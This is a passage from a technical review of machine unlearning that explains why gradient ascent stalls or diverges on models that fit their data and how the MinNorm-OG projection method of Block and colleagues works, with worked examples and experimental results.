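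In the two-point example with λ = 0.01, the cross-leverage is 0.99 and the self-leverage is about 101. Deleting x₂ should therefore change the prediction for x₁ about 1% as much as it changes the prediction for x₂. Gradient ascent on x₂ uses the plain inner products instead, which are 1 and 2, so it changes the prediction for x₁ half as much as the prediction for x₂, whatever the step size.

Training on the retain set while increasing the loss on the forget set does not always help. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) studies logistic regression with a ridge penalty, using the exponential loss e^(−q) as a simpler substitute for the logistic loss. The unlearning method minimises the average loss on the retain set minus the average loss on the forget set. The paper proves that, for forget sets of certain sizes, the result lies on the opposite side of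 the original model from the retrained one. Every step then moves the model further from the retrained one, so stopping early does not help.

Their formulas give a concrete case. Suppose there are 1,000 retained examples and 100 forgotten ones, and one coordinate matters only to 100 of the retained examples and 1 of the forgotten ones. With λ = 0.01, the weight on that coordinate is

- 1.69 in the original model
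- 1.75 in the retrained model
- 1.68 after descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set.

Retraining raises the weight because the deletion removes 9% of all the examples but only 1% of those that use this coordinate, so the remaining examples that use it make up a larger share of the average loss. If the losses were summed instead of averaged, with the same total penalty before and after the deletion, retraining would lower the weight slightly and ascent would at least start in the right direction. The case still shows that a nonzero gradient on the forgotten example does not guarantee a useful update.

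### Text that a language model has memorised

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and is trained with cross-entropy loss. When it has memorised a passage, it assigns nearly all the probability to the correct token at most positions. At those positions, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is close to zero, as in the two-class example.

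*CE-U* (Yang, 2025) identifies this as a basic limitation of gradient ascent, whose gradients vanish where the model is confident and explode where it is not. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that repeated ascent under cross-entropy can make weights and gradients grow without bound. Yang's replacement loss achieved state-of-the-art results with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on TOFU, a benchmark that tests whether a model can forget fictitious authors. But the new loss addresses both vanishing and exploding gradients, so the benchmark result does not show how much the small initial gradients mattered.

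More direct evidence comes from *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), which tracked gradients while removing memorised news articles. The paper's method, mean teacher, approximates a slow form of natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step for its effect on the model's predictions. The paper combined it with several forget losses:

- plain gradient ascent on the text
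- negative preference optimisation (NPO), a variant that weakens the ascent as the model forgets
- negative log-unlikelihood, −log(1 − p), which penalises the model for assigning a high probability to the memorised token.

With plain ascent and NPO, the method had trouble moving away from its starting point, and the gradients were smaller than with negative log-unlikelihood. The formulas predict this. For a choice between two tokens with p = 0.999, the slope is 0.001 for plain ascent and 0.999 for negative log-unlikelihood. NPO starts with the same gradient as plain ascent, up to a constant, because it only weakens the gradient once the model has changed.

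A follow-up test confirmed that the low-loss starting point was the obstacle. Two epochs of training with AdamW, a standard optimiser, moved the model away from that point, and mean teacher then raised the loss on the articles. AdamW succeeds because it divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so even a uniformly tiny gradient produces steps of ordinary length. This may be why the vanishing gradient is less visible in many language-model experiments. But AdamW rescales each parameter separately, so it changes the direction of the step and does not simply subtract the forgotten example's term.

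Small gradients can also affect masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens rather than writing from left to right. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) analyses forget losses that push these models' predictions towards a chosen reference distribution. One of these losses, "anchor-last", has a gradient that includes the model's own probabilities as a factor. The paper proves that this gradient vanishes as the model becomes certain of a memorised token, whatever the reference distribution. The result gives a rate for any prediction close to certainty, so it applies while unlearning is moving the model away from certainty and not only in the limit.

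The choice of loss makes a large difference. Suppose a model gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.999, while the reference gives each 0.5. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, has a slope of about 0.007 when the model's distribution comes first and 0.499 when the reference comes first.

Small gradients also bias ascent towards the wrong parts of a passage. If a model predicts 99 tokens of a 100-token text with probability 0.999 and the other with probability 0.5, the slopes for the 99 memorised tokens add up to about 0.1, while the uncertain token has a slope of 0.5. If the output gradients are similar in length, an ascent step acts mainly on the token the model had learned least well.

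These findings show that the gradient on memorised text can be too small to start unlearning, but not that enlarging it would reproduce retraining. Documents in the same language share vocabulary, grammar and often facts, so they are unlikely to meet the requirement that the data be nearly perpendicular.

### Attribution without the residual

Data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to its training examples, has the same problem with low-loss examples. Geertsema and Geertsema point out that several widely used scores contain the residual as a factor, including the representer weight and TracIn. The representer weight is used to express a prediction as a sum of contributions from training examples. TracIn adds up products of loss gradients at checkpoints saved during training, and is less exposed to the problem because the early checkpoints have larger residuals.

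Their label-change experiments also measured the scale of each estimate, which should be 1. For influence functions, the scale was 0.47 on HIGGS and 0.30 on MAGIC, the two physics datasets, both with logistic loss. It was 0.10 on the ten-class MNIST digits with cross-entropy loss.

With more than two classes, influence functions also lose information about direction. Changing the label of a handwritten 3 to an 8 should affect the model differently from changing it to a 5. But an influence function only estimates the effect of giving the example more or less weight under its current label, so the predicted change is towards or away from "3" in both cases. Geertsema and Geertsema call this "true-class collapse".

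Sensitivity to labels avoids both problems because it uses the output gradient instead of the loss gradient. As in regression, though, using it to reproduce a deletion would require the retrained model's prediction.

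## How can the retrained model be found without the loss gradient?

For a linear model trained from zero, a developer can find the retrained model by removing the part of the original parameters that is orthogonal to all the retained inputs. Instead of the loss gradient, this uses output gradients, which still carry information when the model fits its training data perfectly. Block and colleagues extend the method to neural networks, where it becomes an approximation with weaker guarantees. They first have to define which model to aim for, because many fit the retain set equally well.

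### What a model with zero loss can reveal

Block and colleagues reject zero retain-set loss as a test of unlearning because a linear model trained from zero is a weighted sum of all its training inputs,

θ* = Σ αᵢxᵢ,

including the forgotten ones.

Suppose x_f is the only forgotten input. Each input and θ* can be split into a part in the span of the retained inputs (the set of all their weighted sums) and a part perpendicular to that span. The retained inputs have no perpendicular part, so the perpendicular part of θ* comes only from x_f and equals α_f times the perpendicular part of x_f.

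In the two-point example, the retained input is x₁ = (1, 0, 0), the deleted input is x₂ = (1, 1, 0), and the original model is (1, 2, 0). The part of the model perpendicular to x₁ is (0, 2, 0), a multiple of (0, 1, 0), which is the part of x₂ perpendicular to x₁. If the inputs were photographs, someone with the model and the retained photographs could reconstruct the part of the deleted photograph that is perpendicular to all the retained ones, up to scale and sign. If several photographs had been deleted, they could recover only one weighted sum of those parts.

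### The simplest model that fits the retain set

Block and colleagues define the unlearned model as the simplest of all the models that minimise the retain-set loss. Let Ω(θ) be a measure of complexity, such as the length of the parameter vector. The target is the θ that solves

minimise Ω(θ) subject to θ minimising L(θ; R).

If the model can fit the retain set R exactly, the condition becomes f(θ, x) = y for every example (x, y) in R. The forget set does not appear in this problem, so a unique solution cannot depend on it.

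That protection fails if Ω depends on the forget set. For example, if Ω were the distance from the original parameters, the original model would minimize it with a distance of zero, and nothing would be unlearned. If several models tie for simplest, an algorithm could also choose among them in a way that still reflects the deleted data.

Block and colleagues prefer a simple model because it reveals nothing about the forgotten data and because, in overparameterised settings, the simplest interpolator often makes the best predictions on new data. Neither reason implies that retraining would produce this model, which depends on whether the training algorithm favours the same kind of simplicity.

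### What the choice of measure assumes about training

For linear models trained by gradient descent, the right measure is distance from the starting point. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that if gradient descent reaches an exact fit, it ends at the interpolator closest to where it started, regardless of step size or the use of mini-batches.

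When training starts from zero, the interpolator closest to the start is the shortest one, so Ω should be the length of θ. When it starts elsewhere, such as at (0, 5, 0), Ω should be the distance from that start, which picks (1, 5, 0), as retraining does. Likewise, the natural Ω for a fine-tuned linear model is the distance from its pretrained parameters, because minimizing length would tend to erase what the model learned in pretraining.

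Other optimisers require other measures of distance. Gunasekar and colleagues consider a single training input, (1, 2), with label 1. Starting from parameters (1, 1), gradient descent ends at (0.6, 0.2). A form of mirror descent, which multiplies each parameter by a factor instead of adding to it, ends at (0.5, 0.25). Both models fit the example exactly, but the second minimises an entropy-based distance from the start instead of Euclidean distance. Gunasekar and colleagues also find that the endpoint of natural gradient descent depends on the step size, so a developer using it would need to know the step size as well.

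The solution a network reaches also depends on its architecture. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) proves that a class of linear networks minimises a quantity between a weighted ℓ₁ norm (the sum of absolute values) and a weighted ℓ₂ norm (ordinary length). For the input (1, 2) with label 1, the interpolator with the smallest ℓ₁ norm is (0, 0.5), and the one with the smallest ℓ₂ norm is (0.2, 0.4). The starting weights can also affect which kind of solution a network reaches. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) gives conditions on these weights under which a network with one hidden layer ends at or near the minimum-norm solution.

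Nonlinear networks may have no correct measure to choose. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, study a single ReLU neuron, which outputs θ·x if this is positive and zero otherwise. They prove that no function of the parameters, except one that is constant away from zero, can identify the interpolator that gradient descent with tiny steps reaches when it starts from zero. The length of the parameter vector is only a rough guide, since training can end at a vector up to twice as long as the shortest interpolator.

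Their proof uses three training examples:

- (3, −1, 0), with label 16
- (4, 2, 0), with label 18
- (0, γ, γ), with label 0.

Training ends at (5, −1, s), where s is 0 for γ = 0, about −0.04 for γ = 1 and about −0.21 for γ = 5. Early in training, the neuron's output on the third example is positive, so gradient descent decreases the third parameter. Once the output reaches zero, the example has no further effect, but the change to the third parameter remains.

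Suppose γ = 5 and someone asks to delete the third example. The shortest vector that fits the other two is (5, −1, 0), and retraining gives the same vector. But if the request is to delete nothing, the shortest vector that fits all three examples is still (5, −1, 0), while retraining gives (5, −1, −0.21) again, so unlearning by minimum norm would change a model that should stay the same.

The difference is small in this case and may also be small for typical data. In *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse models with one or two ReLU neurons on random data with n examples and d features, where d exceeds roughly n². When the features are independent with variance 1, gradient descent ends at a distance of order √(n/d) from the minimum-norm solution.

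That result supports the minimum-norm target less than it appears to, because the bound does not show that the gap becomes small relative to the solution. The gap shrinks as features are added, but so does the solution. For labels of a fixed size, a minimum-norm solution that fits a fixed share of the examples also has a length of order √(n/d). For deep networks, the minimum-norm model is best treated as a definition of what unlearning should produce, and only as a loose prediction of what retraining would produce.

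### Replacing the fit with a linear condition

Finding the simplest model that fits R from scratch would amount to retraining. Block and colleagues instead start from the original model, which already fits R, and look for a change Δ that makes it simpler without spoiling the fit. For a retained example (x, y), a first-order approximation of the new prediction is

f(θ* + Δ, x) ≈ f(θ*, x) + ∇f(θ*, x)·Δ.

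The new prediction has to equal y. Because the original model interpolates the data, f(θ*, x) already equals y, which leaves

∇f(θ*, x)·Δ = 0.

So Δ must be orthogonal to the output gradient of every retained example. These linear equations are much easier to handle than the original condition on the network's predictions.

The approximation is accurate only for small changes, so Block and colleagues add a penalty ρ(Δ) on the size or direction of the change, which they call the drift. The full problem is to

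minimise Ω(θ* + Δ) + ρ(Δ)

subject to ∇f(θ*, x)·Δ = 0 for every retained x.

At interpolation under squared loss, this condition allows exactly the flat directions of the retain-set Hessian. The method moves only in these directions, which it can do because Ω, rather than the loss, determines how far to go. An influence function with a pseudo-inverse, by contrast, discards the flat directions of its own Hessian.

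### For a linear model, the answer is a projection

In a linear model, the output gradient is the input itself, so Δ must satisfy x·Δ = 0 for every retained x. The prediction changes by exactly x·Δ, so the first-order approximation has no error and the drift penalty is unnecessary. Block and colleagues prove that the method then finds the exact minimum-norm interpolator of the retain set.

1. Write θ* = p + u, where p lies in the span of the retained inputs and u is perpendicular to it. The allowed changes Δ are exactly the vectors perpendicular to the span.
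2. Since p is perpendicular to both u and Δ, Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖θ* + Δ‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖u + Δ‖². This is smallest when Δ = −u, which leaves θ = p.
3. The vector p fits the retain set, because x·p = x·θ* = y for every retained x. Any other interpolator of R equals p plus a perpendicular vector, so it is longer.

Unlearning is therefore a projection of θ* onto the span of the retained inputs. In the two-point example, with x₂ deleted, the span is the set of multiples of (1, 0, 0), and (1, 2, 0) projects to (1, 0, 0), which is the retrained model. If x₁ is deleted instead, projecting onto the multiples of (1, 1, 0) gives (1.5, 1.5, 0), which again matches retraining. Starting from another interpolator, such as (1, 2, 40), gives the same results.

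The calculation requires the original model and the retained inputs, but doesn't use the forgotten examples or the retained labels. It doesn't need those labels because the original model predicts them exactly. Radić and colleagues proved limits for methods that use only the model and the forget set, but those limits don't apply here because this method uses the retained inputs.

In slides for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Block and colleagues state the linear result for any complexity measure Ω. The result holds for any Ω because the linear condition describes exactly the models that fit R, and Ω only determines which of them is chosen. For example, it would apply when Ω is the distance from a nonzero starting point.

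Recovering the retrained model exactly does not save much computation for linear models, because projecting onto the span of the retained inputs takes about as much arithmetic as solving the regression on R from scratch. Any substantial saving would have to come from networks, where retraining takes far more computation.

### Linear networks and the need for a drift penalty

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. With L layers, its prediction is

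f(θ, x) = c·(A_{L−1} ⋯ A₁x),

which equals w·x for a single vector w, the network's effective predictor. The network can represent only linear functions, but its output is no longer linear in its parameters, so the first-order condition is no longer exact.

A two-layer version of the two-point example has one hidden unit, with input weights A = (a₁, a₂, a₃) and an output weight c, so that w = cA. Vardi and Shamir describe a property of gradient descent with tiny steps, originally due to Du and colleagues, that keeps the layers balanced if training starts near zero. Here, balance means that c and A have the same length. Training on both points then gives, to three decimal places,

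c = 1.495 and A = (0.669, 1.337, 0),

whose product is the familiar (1, 2, 0).

Suppose the developer uses no drift penalty and wants the shortest predictor w that fits x₁. One allowed change is to set c to zero and double A. To first order, removing c lowers the prediction for x₁ by 1 and doubling A raises it by 1, so the condition holds. But because c is zero, the network actually outputs zero for every input. Its predictor has length zero, the shortest possible, so this useless network solves the relaxed problem. Block and colleagues use a counterexample of this kind to show why the drift penalty is necessary.

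Their remedy is a penalty that is infinite if any layer except the first changes. With the other layers fixed, the output is linear in the first layer, so the first-order condition becomes exact again. Write q for the vector A₂ᵀ ⋯ A_{L−1}ᵀc, which combines all the later layers, and u for the part of w perpendicular to the retained inputs. The change to the first layer is

ΔA₁ = −q uᵀ / ‖q‖².

This subtracts u from w and leaves the shortest predictor that fits the retain set. In the two-layer example, A changes from (0.669, 1.337, 0) to (0.669, 0, 0) while c stays at 1.495, which gives w = (1, 0, 0).

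The network's predictions now match those of a retrained network, but its parameters do not. Retraining on x₁ alone from near zero would give c = 1 and A = (1, 0, 0). This network still has c = 1.495, a value that depends on the deleted example. Because the layers were balanced, c² is the length of the original predictor, so its squared length is c⁴ = 5. The retained part accounts for 1 of this, so an observer can infer that the deleted part had length 2.

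Measuring the length of all the parameters, not just the predictor, removes this trace. Let s be the length of the shortest predictor that fits R. The lengths of the L layers must multiply to at least s, and for a fixed product, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. So each layer should have length s^(1/L). Block and colleagues show how to construct such a network once the shortest predictor is known. In the example, s = 1, and the construction gives either c = 1 and A = (1, 0, 0) or c = -1 and A = (-1, 0, 0).

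### Two-layer perceptrons

Block and colleagues also analyse two-layer networks with a nonlinear activation, f(θ, x) = c·φ(Ax), and measure complexity by the number of neurons. They prove that, with a suitable drift penalty, the method produces a network that fits the retain set using no more neurons than there are retained examples. This matches the best known upper bound on the number of neurons needed to fit an arbitrary dataset of that size.

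The number comes from linear algebra. If the input weights A stay fixed, the output is linear in the output weights c, so fitting R means solving one linear equation per retained example. With 100 retained examples and 1,000 neurons, a solvable system has a solution with at most 100 nonzero output weights. The developer can delete the remaining neurons, at least 900 of them, because their output weights are zero.

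This guarantee is much weaker for unlearning than the linear one. An original network with fewer neurons than retained examples already satisfies it. Even when neurons are removed, the remaining ones can keep input weights shaped partly by training on the forget set. The guarantee also doesn't limit how closely the new network's predictions for the forgotten examples resemble the old ones. It shows that the approximation can preserve an exact fit in a nonlinear network while reducing a measure of complexity, but not that the result matches retraining.

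### The MinNorm-OG algorithm

The practical version of the method, MinNorm-OG (OG stands for "orthogonal gradient"), measures complexity by the squared length of all the parameters and uses a simple drift penalty:

Ω(θ) = ‖θ‖² and ρ(Δ) = μ‖Δ‖², with μ ≥ 0.

The algorithm starts from the original model and repeats two steps on batches of retained examples.

1. **Shrink.** Compute output gradients at the current parameters, find the best Δ orthogonal to them, and add it to the parameters.
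2. **Repair.** Take a step of gradient descent on the retain-set loss.

The first step has a closed form. Split the current parameters into p, their projection onto the span of the output gradients, and u, the remainder. The quantity to minimise is then

‖p‖² + ‖u + Δ‖² + μ‖Δ‖²,

and setting its derivative to zero gives

Δ = −u / (1 + μ).

So the step leaves p unchanged and shrinks u. It removes all of u when μ = 0, half when μ = 1, and a tenth when μ = 9. For the linear two-point model with μ = 1, repeated steps take the parameters from (1, 2, 0) to (1, 1, 0), then to (1, 0.5, 0), and on towards (1, 0, 0).

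The vanishing theorem does not apply to this update because the algorithm projects θ itself, which is not zero at interpolation. The repair step does use a loss gradient, which is zero at the start but becomes informative once the first step has disturbed the fit.

In the two-layer version of the example, the disturbance depends strongly on μ. Removing all of u in one step gives c = 0.498 and A = (1.115, 0, 0), which lowers the prediction for x₁ from 1 to 0.56. Removing a tenth of u lowers it only to 0.996. Making the step ten times shorter makes the error a hundred times smaller because a first-order approximation ignores terms that grow with the square of the step. Taking repeated small steps and repairing the fit after each one leads to parameters of the same size and shape as the retrained ones, c = 1 and A = (1, 0, 0). This removes the trace in c that remained when only the first layer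 could change.

The closed form also determines where the algorithm can stop. When the model fits R and the first step uses every retained output gradient, nothing changes only if u = 0, which means that

θ = Σ βᵢ ∇f(θ, xᵢ), summed over the retain set,

for some coefficients βᵢ. This is the first-order condition for the shortest parameter vector that fits R, and it is the regression counterpart of the margin-based criterion for classifiers. In a linear model, only the minimum-norm interpolator satisfies it. In a deep network, many parameter vectors may, including some that are far from the shortest.

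### Data and cost

MinNorm-OG takes the original model and some of the retained examples as input, but not the forget set, so a developer can use it after deleting the forgotten data. It removes whatever the gradients of the retained examples do not support. If other parts of the original training data are also missing, it can also remove what the model learned from them.

Block and colleagues describe the output gradients on the retain set as a much lighter requirement than the inverse Hessian used in earlier theory. With d parameters and k gradients, the developer stores kd numbers instead of the Hessian's d² entries. In an overparameterised model with a single output, k is less than d even if the developer stores a gradient for every retained example.

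The main computation is a QR decomposition, which turns the k gradients into an orthonormal basis Q for their span. The projection is then p = QQᵀθ. The decomposition takes on the order of dk² operations, so doubling the number of gradients quadruples the work.

Memory becomes a constraint before that. For a network with 11 million parameters, 50 gradients contain 550 million numbers, or 2.2 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, 50 gradients would take 700 gigabytes even at 16-bit precision. Protecting every output of a classifier multiplies these figures by the number of classes, because each class has its own output gradient. Block and colleagues used the gradients of only 20 to 50 examples at a time in their experiments.

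### What a small sample of gradients loses

With fewer gradients, the span is smaller and u is larger, so the first step also shrinks components needed to fit other retained examples. Adding a third example, x₃ = (0, 0, 1) with label 4, to the two-point data makes the original model (1, 2, 4), and retraining without x₂ gives (1, 0, 4). If the algorithm samples only the gradient of x₁ and sets μ = 0, the first step produces (1, 0, 0), which removes the 4 needed to fit x₃ along with the forgotten 2.

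The repair step can restore the 4. Gradient descent on x₁ and x₃ takes (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 4), which is the retrained model. The same is true of any linear model. After the first step with μ = 0, the parameters lie in the span of the sampled inputs, and therefore in the span of all retained inputs. Gradient descent on R stays in that span, so if it converges to an exact fit, that fit is the minimum-norm interpolator.

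A smaller sample therefore means relying less on the projection and more on ordinary training. No ordinary training is needed if the sample contains every retained gradient. If the sample is empty and μ = 0, the first step sets the parameters to zero, and the repair step is retraining from scratch.

With no gradients and a larger μ, the first step multiplies all the parameters by μ/(1 + μ), which is ordinary weight decay. MinNorm-OG can be seen as training on the retain set with weight decay that doesn't shrink the parameters in directions that affect the sampled predictions. If μ = 9 and the sample contains only x₁, the first step takes (1, 2, 4) to (1, 1.8, 3.6). Full repair returns the third coordinate to 4 and leaves the second at 1.8. After 22 rounds, the second coordinate is below 0.2.

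Repair works only for examples that the developer still has. If x₃ is gone, nothing restores the 4, and the result is a model trained on x₁ alone. Block and colleagues designed MinNorm-OG to work with a subset of the retain set, since developers may have limited access to the original data. Their exact results, however, require the gradients of the whole retain set. With only a subset, shrinking more removes more of the forget set's influence but also destroys more of what the model learned from the missing examples.

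In a deep network, repair may not undo the damage even with complete access, because gradient descent may fit the neglected examples again but end at a different interpolator. Drawing a new sample for each round spreads the damage across examples, but each round still shrinks directions that the previous one protected.

### Why the guarantees stop short of deep networks

MinNorm-OG outperformed existing methods in Block and colleagues' experiments, but their theorems do not explain its results on deep nonlinear networks. The researchers leave that explanation to future work.

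The proof for deep linear networks does not cover MinNorm-OG, even when it is applied to those networks. The proof relies on a penalty that freezes every layer except the first, while MinNorm-OG lets all the layers move and only discourages long steps. Using the proof's strategy in a nonlinear network would mean freezing every layer except the last, because the output is generally linear only in the last layer's parameters. The frozen layers would then keep whatever they had learned from the forget set.

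Curvature is another obstacle. The first-order condition holds at the current parameters, but output gradients change as the parameters move, sometimes abruptly in ReLU networks. Small steps reduce the error from each round, but a guarantee would also have to show that many rounds of shrinking and repair lead to the intended model rather than to another point that satisfies the first-order condition.

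The definition also assumes that an exact fit minimises the loss. Cross-entropy has no finite minimiser, so there is no set of exact minimisers from which to choose the simplest. A developer can still run the algorithm on a classifier and hold its scores on the retained examples roughly constant, but the target that the theory describes does not exist in that case.

### Projection in continual learning and earlier unlearning methods

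Block and colleagues took the orthogonality condition from continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in sequence without forgetting the earlier ones. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, store output gradients from each finished task. When the network trains on a new task, their method removes from each loss gradient g any component along the stored gradients. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (2020) writes the update as

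θ ← θ − ηΠg,

where Π projects onto the directions orthogonal to the stored gradients.

Farajtabar and colleagues chose output gradients because the loss gradient of a well-fitted example can be close to zero, and it then carries little information about the earlier task. Other continual-learning methods that store old examples and use their loss gradients can have the same problem.

In their experiments, storing a sample of gradients partly protected old predictions. They trained a small network on five versions of the MNIST digits, each with the pixels rearranged differently, and kept 200 gradients per task. After the fifth task, accuracy on the first was 79.5%, compared with 60.6% for ordinary training and 93.2% for a network that could keep training on all the earlier data. Storing more gradients brought diminishing returns, and large learning rates made the method worse because the first-order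 approximation fails over long steps. The stored gradients also became outdated as the parameters changed. MinNorm-OG avoids this problem by recomputing gradients on the retained examples, which it can still access.

Storing gradients is also a problem in continual learning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that memory and the computation per update grow with the number of stored gradients times the number of parameters, and that later methods approximate the span of the gradients with fewer directions. Similar approximations might reduce the memory and computation MinNorm-OG needs for large models, but they would protect fewer predictions.

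Some unlearning methods project a loss gradient in the same way. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (2025) does this for developers who lack the original data. It generates adversarial examples to stand in for each remaining class, uses them to estimate a subspace for each class, and makes the unlearning gradient orthogonal to those subspaces. This limits the damage to the remaining classes, which the paper proves under assumptions about the smoothness and shape of the retain-set loss.

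Such a projection can protect retained predictions, but it doesn't provide a direction for unlearning. In continual learning, the new task provides one, because the network has not yet fitted it and its loss gradient is large. In unlearning, the ordinary loss gradient of a perfectly fitted forget set is zero, so projecting it also gives zero. Block and colleagues criticize earlier projection methods that mix loss ascent and descent for this reason. Their own method gets its direction from the complexity measure, which reflects an assumption about which of the many models that fit the retain set is the right one.

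## What have experiments on models that fit their data shown?

A single gradient step barely changes a model that fits its training data. Repeated steps can change it more, but in experiments the result seldom matches retraining. Gradient ascent tends either to do almost nothing or to ruin the model, and further training on the retain set often leaves the effect of the forgotten data in place. Some combinations of the two work well. Vanishing gradients explain only part of these failures, because unlearning can also fail for reasons unrelated to a perfect fit.

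### How repeated steps differ from one

Training usually stops at a tiny residual rather than at exactly zero. For a linear model with squared loss, one step of gradient ascent on an example moves the parameters by −ηrx, where r is its residual. The prediction falls by ηr‖x‖², so the new residual is

(1 + η‖x‖²) r.

The factor in brackets is always above 1, so the residual grows exponentially. If it starts at 0.000001 and grows by 10% a step, it is 0.014 after 100 steps, reaches 1 after about 145, and is 190 after 200.

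In the two-point model, the residual of x₂ grows by 10% per step when the step size is 0.05. If the residual starts at 0.000001, gradient ascent takes about 152 steps to lower the prediction for x₂ from 3 to 1, which is what the retrained model predicts. By then the parameters are (0, 1, 0), not the retrained model's (1, 0, 0), and the prediction for x₁ has fallen from 1 to 0. If the residual had started at −0.000001, the prediction for x₂ would have risen to 5 in the same number of steps.

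The gradient on the retain set is almost zero, so descent on it barely moves the parameters. Each sufficiently small step on x₁ multiplies its residual by a factor below 1, so the steps keep shrinking. If the residual starts at 0.000001, all the steps together move the parameters by about one millionth, however long training continues.

Descent becomes useful once ascent has disturbed the fit. Suppose each step combines ascent on x₂ with descent on x₁, with an adjustable weight on the descent. The table shows the parameters when the second coordinate reaches zero, assuming it is falling and the step size is small.

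| Weight on descent | Parameters | Prediction for x₁ (label 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 1 | (−0.24, 0, 0) | −0.24 |
| 10 | (0.80, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| 100 | (0.98, 0, 0) | 0.98 |

Descent corrects the damage to x₁, so the growth is increasingly confined to the coordinate that only x₂ determines. With enough weight on descent, the parameters pass close to those of the retrained model, (1, 0, 0), but don't stop there. Whether the second coordinate falls towards 0 or rises towards 4 still depends on the tiny error left over from training.

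Under the logistic loss, ascent starts more slowly than under squared loss, and its steps never grow without limit. For a linear classifier that gives an example probability 0.999, with an input of length 1 and a step size of 0.1, ascent needs about 10,000 steps to bring the margin from 6.9 to 0. Under squared loss, a residual of 0.001 would reach 1 in 73 steps. After the margin reaches 0, it falls by at most 0.1 a step, because the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in magnitude. In a network, a larger output gradient reduces the number of steps needed.

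### Poisoned points on a curve

Block and colleagues ran three experiments comparing methods based on loss gradients with their own method, MinNorm-OG, which shrinks the parameters while preserving predictions on the retained data. In the first, they trained a small network on 50 points from a sine curve and five poisoned points off the curve, then used each method to unlearn the poisoned points. They measured the largest gap between the network's output and the sine curve, and took the median over 20 trials.

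After 100 epochs (passes through the data), the error was 27.7 for gradient ascent, 1.85 for descent on the retain set and 1.07 for MinNorm-OG. After 1,000 epochs, the error for ascent had reached 1,700. Block and colleagues had searched over hyperparameters, so a careless choice of step size is unlikely to explain ascent's large error.

MinNorm-OG clearly did better than descent, but it did not fit the curve well. It scored 1.07, while a flat line at zero would score 1 because the sine curve stays between −1 and 1. The measure is strict because it depends only on the worst point, which may lie in a gap between training points. A network retrained on the 50 clean points would also miss the curve somewhere, so distance from the curve is only a rough guide to distance from the retrained model.

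### Erasing colour

The second experiment used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object and animal. Block and colleagues made coloured and grey copies of the images and trained networks to identify both the content and the colour. The retain set contained only grey images. A model retrained on it would have no examples of any other colour, so it should label every image "grey", even a bright red one.

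An unlearned model therefore has to do well on two measures: its accuracy on the content of grey images, and how close its predicted probability of grey is to 1 for coloured images. A method can easily do well on one by doing worse on the other, so Block and colleagues plotted the best combinations each method achieved across its settings. MinNorm-OG had the best trade-off on both datasets.

This task suits MinNorm-OG because the method looks for a simple model, and the correct model here, which always answers "grey", is simpler than one that tells colours apart. Many real unlearning requests should instead leave the model about as complicated as before, such as a request to delete one person's photographs from a face classifier.

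### From shape to colour

In the third experiment, on representation collapse, unlearning should also produce a simpler model. The retain set consisted of zeros in one colour and ones in another, and the forget set contained a few digits with the colours swapped. The original model had to learn the shapes, because colour alone would have misclassified the swapped digits. Without the swapped digits, colour separates the classes perfectly and is easier to learn than shape. Block and colleagues therefore scored each unlearned model by how often it classified images according to colour.

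Gradient ascent mostly stayed at 0.50. Guessing would score the same in a two-class task, so this score alone is not enough to tell whether ascent left the model unchanged or broke it.

Two methods that mix gradient ascent and descent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB, reached the maximum of 1.00 by ten epochs, so MinNorm-OG can't have beaten them at that point. NegGrad+ lowers the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. SCRUB keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to match its outputs on the retain set and differ from them on the forget set.

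SCRUB's success is surprising because its forget term cannot change the model at the start. The two copies of the model are identical then, so the divergence between their predictions is zero, and so is its gradient. Something else, such as the small remaining loss on the retain set, has to change the model first.

### What the three experiments leave open

None of the three experiments included an influence function. This hardly matters for models that fit their data exactly, because an influence function would leave the model unchanged. For networks that fit their data only approximately, the experiments don't show how much an influence function would have changed them, or whether the change would have been in a useful direction.

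Block and colleagues also ran every method with AdamW, which takes steps of normal size even when the gradients are tiny. The experiments therefore give little evidence of how long plain gradient steps would stall. The use of AdamW may also explain why running ascent for ten times as many epochs raised its error only about 60-fold in the sine experiment, even though the error of plain ascent under squared loss can grow exponentially.

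Some of the original models did not fit their data exactly either, because Block and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks with weight decay, which leaves small nonzero loss gradients at the minimum. The experiments are good evidence that MinNorm-OG can outperform common methods on small problems where many models fit the data. They are weaker evidence that vanishing gradients caused the other methods' errors, since an ascent run that ended with an error of 1,700 must have had nonzero gradients.

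### Why larger networks can be easier to unlearn

A much larger set of experiments seems to point the other way. Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, varied the width of image classifiers and found that unlearning worked best on the overparameterised ones. They counted a network as overparameterised if its training error was below 0.1%. Across 64,656 unlearning runs, they tested five methods:

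- NegGrad+
- SCRUB
- training on random labels for the forget set
- SalUn, which updates only the weights that respond most strongly to the forget set
- L1-sparsity, which trains on the retain set with a penalty on the sum of the parameters' absolute values.

For privacy, Alon and Dar tested whether a membership inference attack could detect that the forgotten examples had been in the training data. For bias removal, they wanted the network to make more errors on the forget set. In both cases the network also had to stay accurate on test images. They did not compare the unlearned networks with retrained ones, so their results are compatible with the vanishing theorem.

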